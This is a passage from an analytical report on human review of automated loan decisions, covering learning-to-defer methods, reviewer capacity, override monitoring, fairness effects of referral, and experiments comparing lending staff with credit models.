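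In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed training the model and the referral rule together. Because a count of errors is hard to minimise directly, researchers minimise a smoother formula instead. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 that the formula Madras and colleagues used might not lead to the best rule even with unlimited data, and they offered a formula that would. They also argued that the model should specialise in the cases it keeps, so their training did not penalise it for mistakes on cases referred to a person.

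Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that this specialisation makes the system fragile. If half the reviewers are ill, the model has to decide cases it was never trained to get right. Alves and colleagues instead train the model on all cases and estimate the reviewers' accuracy separately, which seems safer for a lender whose staffing varies from day to day.

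The method also requires data on which past decisions were right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), by Leitão and colleagues, points out that learning to defer cannot handle selective labels, which arise here because outcomes are missing for refused applicants. A lender could have senior staff reread a sample of files and treat their decisions as the right answers, but the rule would then learn to imitate the senior staff, including their mistakes.

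Individual reviewers' accuracy is hard to measure as well. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compares doctors with a machine-learning model on pregnancy checkups in China. Doctors with at least 300 diagnoses wrongly flagged an average of 23.6% of healthy cases, with a standard deviation of 23.0 percentage points across doctors. The median doctor had made only about 400 diagnoses, so part of this spread was chance.

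A lender would face the same difficulty. A reviewer who reads 40 files a day from a band where the model has a 15% error rate sees 120 errors in 20 working days. If she catches 60, her detection rate is probably between 41% and 59%. If only six of the 120 errors involved seasonal workers, the lender would know almost nothing about how well she judges that group.

### When reviewers are scarce

A lender that applies its referral rules to each file separately can send reviewers more work than they have time for. Suppose the lender with 10,000 applications a day refers 8% of them and each file takes 12 minutes. The 800 files need 160 hours of review, or 20 reviewers working eight hours each. If the lender widens the band so that 12% are referred and hires nobody, the same staff have eight minutes for each of 1,200 files. To keep spending 12 minutes on each file, the lender would need 30 reviewers.

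If the 20 reviewers kept spending 12 minutes on each file in the wider band, 400 more files would go unread each day, and 2,000 applicants would be waiting after five working days. Even at 8%, files take up the reviewers' whole day. If reviewers should spend only about 80% of their day on files, so that a busy morning doesn't create a long queue, the lender needs 25 reviewers.

Widening the band can also reduce the number of errors caught. If the model is wrong on 8% of the 400 additional files, the wider band contains 152 errors instead of 120. At 12 minutes a file, the reviewers caught half of the 120, or 60. At eight minutes, they have to catch more than 39% of the 152 to exceed that. They also see more correct decisions that they could wrongly overturn. At a false-override rate of 4%, false overrides rise from about 27 a day to 42, and haste might raise the rate.

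When reviewers are short of time, each referral takes minutes away from another file, so the lender should rank files by expected gain per minute. A complicated file with an expected gain of $120 that takes half an hour is worth $4 a minute, while a payslip check with an expected gain of $60 might take five minutes and be worth $12 a minute. A lender that ranked files by total expected gain would read the complicated one first and gain less from its reviewers' time.

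Reviewers' skills also matter to the ranking. If one analyst is better than her colleagues at everything, ordinary learning to defer sends her every case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* suggests giving her only the hardest cases, on which the others are most likely to fail. Alves and colleagues' method does this for a batch of cases, such as one day's work. It estimates how likely each analyst and the model are to be right on each case, then searches for the assignment that maximizes the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's limit.

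They tested the method on a public dataset of one million synthetic applications to open bank accounts, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A gradient-boosting model flagged suspicious applications, and the method divided these between nine simulated analysts and a second model. In the main setting, they counted a missed fraud as about 18 times as bad as rejecting an honest applicant, and in the others as about 4 or 88 times as bad. The method did as well as earlier ones or better in every setting, and reduced the weighted total of mistakes by an average of 8.4%.

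This is only modest evidence for lenders. Alves and colleagues simulated the analysts by changing some of the correct answers, and made sure each analyst was, on average, better than rejecting every flagged application. Even so, in the main setting with fewer alerts, the analysts stopped about 83% of the frauds they saw but also rejected about 28% of the honest applicants. The test also gave the model and each analyst roughly a tenth of the cases, so it measured how well the method matched cases to people, but not whether nine-tenths of the flagged cases were worth a person's time.

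Real analysts' decisions are expensive to collect, so *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) provides a larger set of simulated decisions, covering 50 simulated analysts and 300 test scenarios. Researchers can use it to compare methods on equal terms. A lender would still have to test the chosen method on its own staff, who may get tired, talk to one another or change their behaviour when they learn why a file has reached them.

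### When referral widens gaps between groups

Referring uncertain cases to a person can make the remaining automatic decisions more accurate on average without making them more accurate for every group. Jones and colleagues showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), a study of models that decline to answer when their confidence is low. The study was not about loans, but the same effect could occur in lending.

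Suppose a model decides on 1,000 applicants from a majority group and gets 900 right. Its confidence is low for 200 of the 1,000 decisions, including 80 of the 100 wrong ones. In a minority group of 100 applicants, it gets 70 right. Its confidence is low for 25 of these 100 decisions, but they include only 5 of the 30 wrong ones, because the model has learned a misleading pattern and assigns high confidence to decisions based on it.

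| Share of decisions that are right | Majority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides every case | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Automatic decisions left after referral | 97.5% | 66.7% | 30.8 points |
| All decisions, if reviewers are right on 90% of referred cases | 96% | 72.5% | 23.5 points |

Across both groups, the accuracy of the automatic decisions rises from 88% to 95%, so a lender that looked only at the average would think the referral rule was working well. Once the reviewers' decisions are included, both groups do better than before, the majority by 6 points and the minority by 2.5. Jones and colleagues studied only the cases the model kept, and left the cost of referral and unequal referral rates to later work. The final decisions, and who has to wait for them, matter more to a lender than the automatic ones.

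They also found that declining to answer can work well if the model is equally accurate for every group when it decides all cases. A lender could therefore correct the model before adding a referral band. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey of methods for handling changed data, reports that they did this with group distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that, roughly, concentrates on the group for which the model currently does worst. The lender has to know each applicant's group, at least in its training data. A lender without this information can instead refer more files of a kind that past audits have found to be unreliable, such as those with two part-time incomes, although these applicants would then wait more often than others.

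### Resetting the thresholds

A referral band that suited last year's applicants may be too wide or too narrow for this year's. The lender can get some indication of this from how often its reviewers override the model. The FDIC defines the high-side override rate as the share of applicants above the cutoff whom the lender refused, and the low-side rate as the share below it whom the lender approved. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process*, frequent overrides suggest that the scoring system doesn't match the lender's policies or aims, and inconsistent ones can lead to unlawful discrimination. The FDIC compares a high volume of overrides to having no cutoff at all, although it accepts a temporary rise while staff get used to a new system.

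A low override rate may mean that the model is right or that reviewers accept whatever it recommends, so the lender has to look at how the overrides turned out. For this purpose, *Model Management Best Practices*, from the American credit-scoring company FICO, recommends giving every override a specific reason code and avoiding labels such as "miscellaneous". If approvals coded "new job confirmed" repay well and those coded "long-standing customer" do not, the lender can keep allowing overrides for the first reason and restrict them for the second.

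This works for low-side overrides because the applicants receive loans. High-side overrides leave no repayment record, so if there are many, FICO suggests approving a small portion anyway. Suppose a lender does this with 200 randomly chosen applicants whom its reviewers wanted to refuse, and 16 default. This 8% default rate is well below the break-even point of 16.7%, so the reviewers have been turning away profitable customers. Four defaults among 50 applicants would give the same rate, but the result could too easily be due to chance to justify a change.

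The FDIC seems to disagree, since it says that lending to people a bank would otherwise reject, just to improve a model, is too expensive and potentially harmful. It prefers "reject inference", which means estimating how refused applicants would have performed. But FICO's suggestion concerns people the model had already accepted, so the expected losses are smaller. If the reviewers were right and 30% of the 200 defaulted, the test would cost the lender about $160,000. It would also leave 60 people with debts they could not repay, so the lender should exclude anyone whose file shows they cannot afford the loan.

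Overrides occur only on referred files, so they can't be used to measure the error rate outside the band. To estimate that rate, the lender needs to review a random sample of the applications it did not refer. Checking 1% of the 9,200 unreferred files each day takes 92 reviews, or a little over 18 hours of work. After 20 working days the lender has 1,840 results. If 37 of those decisions were wrong, the error rate outside the band is probably between 1.4% and 2.6%. Reviewers can check these files after the decision, and they should not see the model's answer until they have recorded their own.

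The lender can then move each edge of the band separately. Suppose it samples more heavily just outside the band and finds that the model is wrong on 8% of the files on each side. For approvals, a pause breaks even at an error rate of 3.7%, so the lender should extend the band to include these files. For refusals, the break-even rate is 13.8% even with the applicant's losses included, so the lender should leave that edge where it is. If the error rate just inside either edge falls below break-even, the lender should narrow the band on that side.

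A more reliable test is to randomly assign applications near an edge of the band to automatic decision or referral and compare the results. The FDIC describes a similar practice for existing credit card accounts, in which a lender tries a "challenger" strategy on some accounts and keeps its current "champion" strategy on the rest. The lender can use errors that reviewers find to make a first adjustment within weeks. Defaults take many months to appear, and the lender may have changed its model by then, so it has to record which model version and band applied to each loan.

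## Simulated loan decisions and interviews with lending staff

A lender that refers applications to its staff needs to know whether they correct the model's mistakes or just accept its decisions. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the European Union's own institutions, considers human oversight meaningful only if a person's active involvement improves the decisions. A lender can most easily measure how often its reviewers agree with the model, but that rate is very weak evidence of whether they improve its decisions.

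### How to tell control from ratification

Suppose Anna and Paul each review the same 1,000 loans that a model has approved, including 30 it should have rejected. Each overrides the model 30 times. Anna catches 24 of the errors, and Paul catches one.

| | Anna | Paul | Someone who signs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Errors caught, out of 30 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
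| Right decisions overturned, out of 970 | 6 | 29 | 0 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 3.3% | 0% |
| False-override rate | 0.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 12 | 58 | 30 |

A perfect reviewer would also agree with the model 97% of the time. Paul did about as well as if he had picked 30 files at random, which would have caught 0.9 errors on average. He leaves the lender with almost twice as many wrong decisions as someone who signs everything, even though he looks like an active reviewer. With the earlier values for approved loans ($4,000 for a wrongful approval, $500 for a false override and $55 for the review and the delay), Anna's work gains the lender $38,000 and Paul's loses it $65,500.

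The lender needs both rates to judge a reviewer. A reviewer who refused every applicant would have detection and false-override rates of 100%. When the two rates are equal, the overrides are unrelated to the model's errors. A reviewer shows some judgement only if her detection rate is higher than her false-override rate, and the costs determine how much higher it has to be.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, lowers a reviewer's detection rate. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a model's advice even when the model is more accurate than the person, and it raises the false-override rate. The same reviewer can show both biases, for example by trusting the model on ordinary files but distrusting it whenever an applicant reminds her of someone who defaulted.

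A lender can rarely calculate either rate from its ordinary records, because it doesn't know which decisions were wrong. It could slip files with known answers into the queue, but it would need many of them for a precise estimate. If Anna caught 24 of 30 planted errors, her true detection rate would probably be between 63% and 90%. Researchers can measure these rates more easily, because they can design a task in which they know the right answer to every case.

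### Bankers choosing between borrowers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran an experiment of this kind in 2023 with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and 706 from human resources. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the three steps of building it.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. For the lending part, each applicant imagined receiving a loan of 100 points, which would grow to 300, and decided how many points, if any, to give back to the banker. The average repayment was 108 points. For the hiring part, the applicants added up short rows of numbers for five minutes and completed 61 sums on average.

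The researchers then trained random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. A "generic" model used each applicant's age, education, income, nationality, gender and score on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality, which reduced measured accuracy in lending from 91.7% to 84.5%. The model was "fair" only in the sense that it did not use these two facts, since other inputs, such as income and age, can still differ between men and women.

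Between June and August, the professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. A third of them decided without a model. The rest also saw each applicant's grades from one of the models, both overall and for each characteristic. The researchers told these participants whether their model took gender and nationality into account, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The bankers earned €4.30 for every 100 points that one of their chosen borrowers repaid.

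| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: points repaid by the borrowers they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Bankers: points the recommended borrowers would have repaid | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Recruiters: sums solved by the workers they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Recruiters: sums the recommended workers would have solved | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The bankers did about as well as if they had chosen at random, and the advice did not help them. Always following it would have raised repayments by 10 points with the generic model and by almost 8 with the fair one. The recruiters could have gained about five extra sums from the generic model and just over one from the fair one.

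These averages also suggest that the bankers did not reliably tell good recommendations from bad ones, although they don't measure how often the bankers caught a bad one. If the bankers had followed the good recommendations and rejected the bad ones, their borrowers would have repaid more than the recommended borrowers, but they repaid less. The true gap may be smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people the models later graded. Without a separate test group, the models probably looked better than they would have with new applicants.

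The bankers also had no information that the models lacked. They could not phone an employer or ask about a gap in somebody's income, which is how a reviewer would normally improve on a score. The experiment therefore fairly represents reviewers who only reread the model's data, but it probably underestimates those who make inquiries.

### Following both models equally, and following neither much

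The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, which ran the study, has summarised these results in two ways that seem to conflict. Its article *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that the human overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Ten months later, its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that the overseers were just as likely to follow a model whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair.

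Both statements are consistent with a figure in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Participants chose an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the model graded that person two steps above the other. Someone who ignored the grades would have done so about 50% of the time, and someone who always followed them 100% of the time. The earlier article describes how weak the models' influence was, and the later one compares the two models, whose influence was about equal. The later statement is therefore not evidence that staff usually obey a biased model.

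A small influence can still change who gets a loan. In the whole sample, participants without AI tended to prefer women and Germans. The generic model graded Germans higher than Italians, and participants who saw its grades chose Italians less often. The conference paper reports that the preference for women disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one. The longer report says both models reduced the preference for women, and finds the shift to preferring men among male participants.

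These estimates combine bankers and recruiters, so they can't be taken as the effect on lending. When deciding alone, the bankers showed no significant preference by gender, nationality or age, and gave more weight to income than the recruiters did. A fair model therefore had less discrimination to remove from the bankers' choices, although a generic model could still have added some.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested the worry that fair models might help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a banker prefers men and will choose a man unless the woman is at least two points better. The woman's true quality is 7 and the man's is 6. With a perfectly accurate model, the banker sees a gap of one point and always chooses the man. Without the model, he estimates their quality roughly, so he will sometimes rate the woman 8 and the man 5 and choose her. The experiment gave no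 sign of this effect, as participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as without one.

The conference paper concludes that the participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. This is a reasonable reading, since they would have earned more by following the model's advice. But they accepted its recommendations 55% of the time, and may have been unsure whether to trust it because they had no record of its past successes.

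Telling participants about the model's design made little difference. Those given the generic model were warned about it, but they rated it just as fair as the others rated the fair model. Bankers reported relying on the AI less than recruiters did, but participants who reported relying on it heavily were no more likely than others to have followed its recommendations. Asking reviewers may therefore be an unreliable way to learn about human review.

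### What the bankers and recruiters said afterwards

Given that warning, the interviews are better evidence of how professionals think about their job than of how they behave in it. The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each, and seven of them later joined group workshops. It is unclear how many interviewees were bankers, because one table in the report gives four and another lists nine.

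The interviewees mostly liked AI as a tool for handling data, were more hesitant about letting it guide decisions, and doubted that it could judge soft qualities such as an applicant's performance in an interview. They thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases. One banker said that people with an unusual risk profile could still get a loan if she had spoken to them and could justify her assessment, but the experiment did not allow any contact with applicants.

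They also combined facts in ways that could let discrimination in unnoticed. An Italian banker, thinking aloud about two applicants, said she learned little from the woman's gender, but she inferred from the other applicant's German nationality that he might have better working conditions and wages, even though income was already listed separately. A reviewer who reasons this way may sincerely believe she is assessing ability to pay.

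Several interviewees said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it reflected their company's strategy. A German participant asked whether he should take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". If this attitude is common, reviewers may catch errors that cost their employer money but leave those that harm only the applicant. A lender that looks only at a reviewer's overall detection rate could miss this, so it should calculate separate rates for wrongful approvals and wrongful denials.

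The participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Because of selective labels, a bank can fully provide that feedback only for the loans it grants.

### When reviewers step in

The Joint Research Centre's results extend earlier work. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to make predictions about loan applicants and defendants awaiting trial with help from a risk score. The researchers varied how they presented the score and how participants used it. Some versions improved the predictions, but participants could not judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions in any version, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. The participants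 were members of the public with no training in lending, so the study is mainly useful as an early sign that people who are shown a score still do not know when to doubt it.

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, according to a summary by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. If loan reviewers behaved the same way, their detection rate would be lower than their false-override rate. For example, they might overturn 3% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. The lender would then catch more errors by choosing the same number of decisions to overturn at random.

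One possible explanation is that people and models find the same cases hard, as in the earlier example of the seasonal workers. People would then mostly correct the cases where they happen to feel sure. Sele and Chugunova did not study lending, so applying this explanation there is a guess.

Professionals with information of their own have sometimes done much better. Lee and colleagues describe research by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff at a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed risk score was wrong, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. Hotline staff hear things on a call that are not in a database, as loan officers do when they talk to applicants.

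Discretion can also make outcomes worse for one group. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a bail reform in Kentucky, where a risk score set the default recommendation. Judges set harsher bond conditions than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. A lender should therefore calculate false-override rates for each group of applicants, because a reviewer who is accurate on average can still overturn far more good decisions for some groups than for others.

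Lee and colleagues' own experiment tested whether experts respond to a score. During the 2021–22 admissions cycle at a selective American university, they randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score shown to admissions officers with each of 19,545 applications. The models were trained on slightly different historical data and put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Showing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

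The admissions officers were short of time because applications had risen and many no longer included test scores. This pressure did not noticeably make them rely on the model's score, though it might be expected to. That is evidence against ratification, but it isn't evidence of control. Officers whose decisions don't depend on the score won't pass on its errors, but they also won't benefit when it is right. Nobody can calculate a detection rate for admissions decisions, because they have no agreed right answer. In lending, a reviewer who ignored the model entirely would be making the decision herself, with her own error rate.

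Rare errors are difficult to study in a short session. If a model is wrong on 3% of files, a participant who judges 12 files will most likely see no errors. Seeing 30 errors takes about 1,000 files, or 25 working days at 40 files a day. Researchers can make errors more common, but a participant who finds one in every fifth file has good reason to keep looking. A reviewer who rarely finds one may be less alert, so a detection rate measured with frequent errors could overstate how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work.

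Another approach is to change what the reviewer sees, for example by showing only whether the risk is above or below a threshold. People often reason badly with probabilities, so a loan officer may overreact to a difference between 12% and 16% that should not change her decision. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, report that in an earlier experiment with loan underwriters, signals designed along these lines improved decisions despite containing less information.

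In their registered follow-up, they plan to recruit 200 to 300 loan officers, underwriters and processors. In the first stage, each participant makes decisions with five types of signal. In the second, half get a threshold fitted to their own earlier decisions, a quarter all get the same general threshold, and the rest get a type of signal that performed well in the first stage. The main outcome is the share of correct decisions. In March 2026, nine months after the planned end, the trial registry still listed the experiment as ongoing, with no results, data or paper.

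A personal threshold is attractive because Anna and Paul need different help. But a lender would have to fit it to a reasonable number of past decisions with known outcomes, and refit it if the officer changed her behaviour in response.

### Traffic lights in German banks

Experiments fix what a participant may do, but in a bank a reviewer's influence depends on her authority and on how colleagues and software pass cases to her. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) examined this influence for consumer loans of up to about one million euros in Germany. They began with published material, held a roundtable with 13 experts, and then held 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The others included debt counsellors, lawyers, and representatives of the credit bureau Schufa and the financial regulator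 BaFin. The researchers used the answers to map who does what between an application and a decision.

The banks' software combined each bank's own data with an external credit score and showed the result as a traffic light. The interviewees said these systems followed rules set by management and did not use machine learning, so the study is about older technology than the gradient-boosting models many lenders now use.

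| Signal | What usually happens | What staff can change |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The bank approves the loan | Little, though one lender reportedly refuses a loan if an employee has a bad feeling about it |
| Yellow | A risk analyst reviews the application | A lot, because the analyst decides largely independently of the system |
| Red | The bank refuses the loan | Little, unless staff treat the case as an exception and process it manually |

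HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from the Berlin institute that carried out the research, explains that when the data is clear, front-desk employees have no authority over the decision. They influence it earlier by helping applicants fill in the form, and the errors they prevent there never reach the model. Because this involves no override, it would be missing from both the detection rate and the false-override rate. People who apply online without help don't get this check.

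Staff could sometimes bypass the system for applicants whose situation did not fit the form. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment and would start drawing his pension in ten months. The payment was enough to cover the gap, but the software registered only that he had no income. The employee had specific information that the model lacked, and the correction seems sound. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and consider it a distinct role for people in automated lending.

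The same freedom can produce false overrides. A business adviser reported hearing colleagues in the credit department reject a customer because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. A single default is very weak evidence. A bank that has made 20 loans in a sector with a true default rate of 5% has a 64% chance of seeing at least one default.

The interviewees valued long experience highly. Züger and colleagues note that experience can make decisions faster and better, but can also become unexamined routine. If nobody tests refusals, an analyst with ten years of experience may have learned a lot about which approvals go wrong but very little about which refusals were mistakes.

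An analyst's willingness to disagree with the software also depends on what her employer rewards and punishes. A bonus tied to loan volume gives her a reason to approve, while one tied to accurate forecasts gives her a reason to be careful. Fear of blame can lead her to accept the system's decision. If she has to answer for a default after overriding a refusal, but never after agreeing with the system, agreement is the safe choice for her even when she thinks the system is wrong. Züger and colleagues list a bank's "error culture" among the influences on its staff, along with how much freedom analysts have, how they see their profession, and whether they understand the system.

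Many employees did not understand the system. Some who used its recommendations every day called it AI, while managers explained that it was a set of fixed rules. The difference affects what a reviewer should look for. Fixed rules fail in predictable cases, such as when an applicant has a type of income that the form has no field for. A learned model can also fail because this year's applicants differ from those in its training data, and a reviewer cannot find those failures by checking a list of rules. HIIG warns in its summary that staff who do not know a system's limits may accept its advice uncritically or question it too much.

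Züger and colleagues conclude that human knowledge is indispensable at the current level of automation, especially for exceptions. Their examples make this plausible, but the people who gave them had an interest in believing it. The researchers also did not compare the banks' decisions with what full automation would have produced, though they recommend doing so in future work. Without that comparison, the study is good evidence that German lending staff can change decisions, but weak evidence that their changes are improvements on balance.

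### Stakes, repayment and routine

The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had little money at risk. Always following the generic model would have earned them an extra 10 points on average, or 43 cents. A loan officer held responsible for a bad loan has far more to lose. This might make her more careful than the participants were, or it might lead her to follow the model's recommendation to avoid blame, and the experiment cannot show which.

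Repayment in the experiment also differed from repayment of a real loan. Applicants decided within minutes how much of an imaginary profit to share, and nobody lost a job or fell ill before the money was due. The bankers were in effect guessing a stranger's generosity from facts such as age and income, and unsurprisingly found this hard. The game had an advantage over real lending because all 528 applicants stated what they would repay, so the researchers knew what the rejected ones would have done.

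Making 12 choices in one sitting, which the researchers capped at 44 minutes for bankers, also could not reproduce the effect of reading thousands of similar files. Over months, an officer may learn where the model goes wrong, or she may stop checking because it is usually right. The best way to find out is to follow officers as they work on real applications. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

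## Randomised experiments inside lending companies

Lenders tend to give difficult applications to staff and easy ones to software. If the loans that staff approve default more often, the difficulty of the applications may be the reason. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who handles each application, or what help a reviewer gets. Researchers have run at least four such experiments with companies granting real credit. One took place in car lending and one in trade credit, and in two others loan evaluators worked alongside an algorithm.

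### Underwriters and an equation

Americans who buy a car on credit often borrow through the dealer. The dealer sends the application to several lenders, which can decline it or bid for the loan, and then picks the best bid. In 2013, a large lender in this market introduced software that could make the whole credit decision. The lender randomly assigned each application to the software or to an underwriter, an employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared the resulting loans in *Rise of the Machines*.

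About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealers went through this draw and led to about 140,000 loans, roughly half from each group. The data run to July 2019. The borrowers had poor credit records, and more than a fifth of them defaulted. The average loan was about $17,800 over 69 months, at about 19% interest.

The software was simpler than many models now in use. In their online appendix, Jansen and colleagues describe it as an equation whose weights came from a regression, a standard method for estimating how much each factor matters. The underwriters followed a guideline that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), an early draft of the paper, reports that dealers occasionally gave the underwriters extra information that helped a borrower get credit.

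In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues reported that the underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% on the money invested. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative gain of 10.2%, and defaulted 1.6 percentage points less often, a relative drop of 6.8%. Part of the profit is a forecast, because many loans were still running when the data ended. Among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, the machine's profit advantage was almost the same, at 2.5 points.

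Borrowers paid for some of this profit, because the machine's interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher. That adds about $300 to the interest on an average loan over its full term. The profit gap is about $480 a loan, so the higher rate explains at most two-thirds of it, and probably much less, since many borrowers repaid early or defaulted. Higher rates should also have made the machine lose some auctions, but it ended up with about as many loans as the underwriters.

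In the 2020 draft, Jansen and colleagues found no difference in defaults between the two groups of loans in the first 12 or 18 months. The machine's loans had defaulted 6.9% less often after 24 months and 8.3% less often after 36. A lender that compared its staff with its software after 18 months would have concluded that they were equally good.

Automating the decision also shortened the time to payout by only about half a day, or 4.3%. Lenders in this market spend several days verifying the application before they pay the dealer, so the underwriter's decision was a small part of the total wait.

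### Complex loans and the 125% limit

In this experiment, people did worst on complicated applications, even though soft information could matter most there. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by how inaccurate default forecasts had been for similar loans in the past. The machine's advantage grew with both complexity and the borrower's risk. The table shows how much more profit the machine's loans earned, in percentage points, with borrowers divided into thirds by credit score and by debt relative to income.

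| | High debt | Medium debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

According to the paper's published summary, the underwriters and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. This seems a little generous to the underwriters, because the machine was 2.6 points ahead even for borrowers with high scores and low debts.

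These results raise doubts about referring the hardest files to staff, because the underwriters did worst relative to the machine on the kind of file that a referral band often contains. They might have done better if they had seen the machine's estimate, but they did not see it in this experiment.

The underwriters' pay may explain part of the gap. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, notes that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. The lender restricted high-risk borrowers' loans when the loan-to-value ratio, the loan divided by the value of the car, was above 125%. Loans above that limit needed an exception and a higher interest rate, which made the lender's bid less attractive to the dealer. An underwriter who wanted to win a risky loan therefore had a good reason to keep the ratio at or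 just under 125%.

The underwriters' loans did cluster just below the limit. Their borrowers there had lower credit scores, heavier debts and more past bankruptcies than the machine's borrowers at the same ratio. The underwriters charged lower rates than the machine on both sides of the limit, but the difference was 0.27 points larger just below it. The machine's profit advantage was 7.5 points just below the limit, compared with 2.7 points overall, and its loans there were about 8 points less likely to default within three years. Jansen and colleagues found no sign that the underwriters had inflated the cars' values to get under the limit.

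Every loan at 124.9% complied with the rule, so a colleague checking one of these files would probably have approved it. The pattern shows only when somebody counts the loans on each side of the limit, so a later audit of the portfolio is well suited to finding it.

Indarte points out that the effects of complexity and pay are hard to separate, because complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. She suggests testing whether the clustering at 125% is stronger among complex loans. The answer matters because changing the underwriters' pay could help only if they were able to judge complex loans but had little reason to.

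The experiment compares underwriters with full automation of the credit decision, so it does not test the effect of human review on automated decisions. No underwriter checked the machine's decisions, so there were no overrides to study and no way to measure how often reviewers catch errors. The machine could be better than the underwriters and still make mistakes that an underwriter would catch. Jansen and colleagues also had no data on rejected applicants. As Indarte notes, this makes it impossible to confirm that the machine and the underwriters received similar applications, or to identify wrongful denials by either. The result may not apply to small-business lending, where soft information matters more, or to other consumer loans, because people who need a car to get to work have a strong reason to keep paying for it.

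### A slider for trade credit

A company that delivers goods and lets the customer pay later is making a loan, known as trade credit. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 such lenders, which together sold to almost 500,000 businesses. All of them used Credit2B, a platform that collects payment records and other data about business customers. A neural network on the platform predicted whether each customer would pay on time and turned the prediction into a credit score and a recommended credit line, the most the customer should owe at once.

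Half of the lenders, chosen at random, received a slider. They could move it up or down from the recommended credit line to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation but could still depart from it, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with automated ones. Departures from the recommended lines increased by 18% more among the lenders with the slider.

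These lenders moved credit between customers without extending more in total, and their increases were much larger on average than their cuts. For instance, a supplier might cut ten customers' credit by $1,000 each and give two others an extra $5,000 each.

Costello and colleagues then compared how customers' payments and credit scores changed in the two groups. Lenders with the slider did better overall, but the results differed sharply by type of customer.

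| Type of customer | Credit risk among lenders with the slider |
|---|---|
| Private firm with no public accounts and no social media | Improved |
| Private firm with social media accounts | No clear difference |
| Public firm | No clear difference |
| Firm for which lenders competed strongly | Worsened, while later sales orders rose |

The gain among very opaque firms fits the idea that a reviewer helps most when she has information missing from the model's data. A supplier may have heard that a customer's owner is ill or that its warehouse is half empty. For a firm with public accounts or an active social media page, the model's data already included much of what the supplier could find out. Human knowledge may help with even fewer firms when models use more kinds of data than Credit2B's did in 2019.

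In interpreting the results for contested customers, a decision that increases the risk of late payment is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a generous credit line brings in an extra order with a $3,000 profit, but adds a 5% chance of losing goods that cost $7,000. The expected loss is $350, so the supplier is right to take the risk. A model trained only to predict late payment would still recommend against it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have been weighing sales against credit risk, which the model could not do.

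The car underwriters also accepted more risk to win business. In trade credit, the company that profits from the sale also bears the loss if the customer doesn't pay, but in car lending, the underwriter received $41 for the contract while her employer bore most of the loss. A lender therefore has to decide what it wants from a loan before it can tell whether an override was a mistake.

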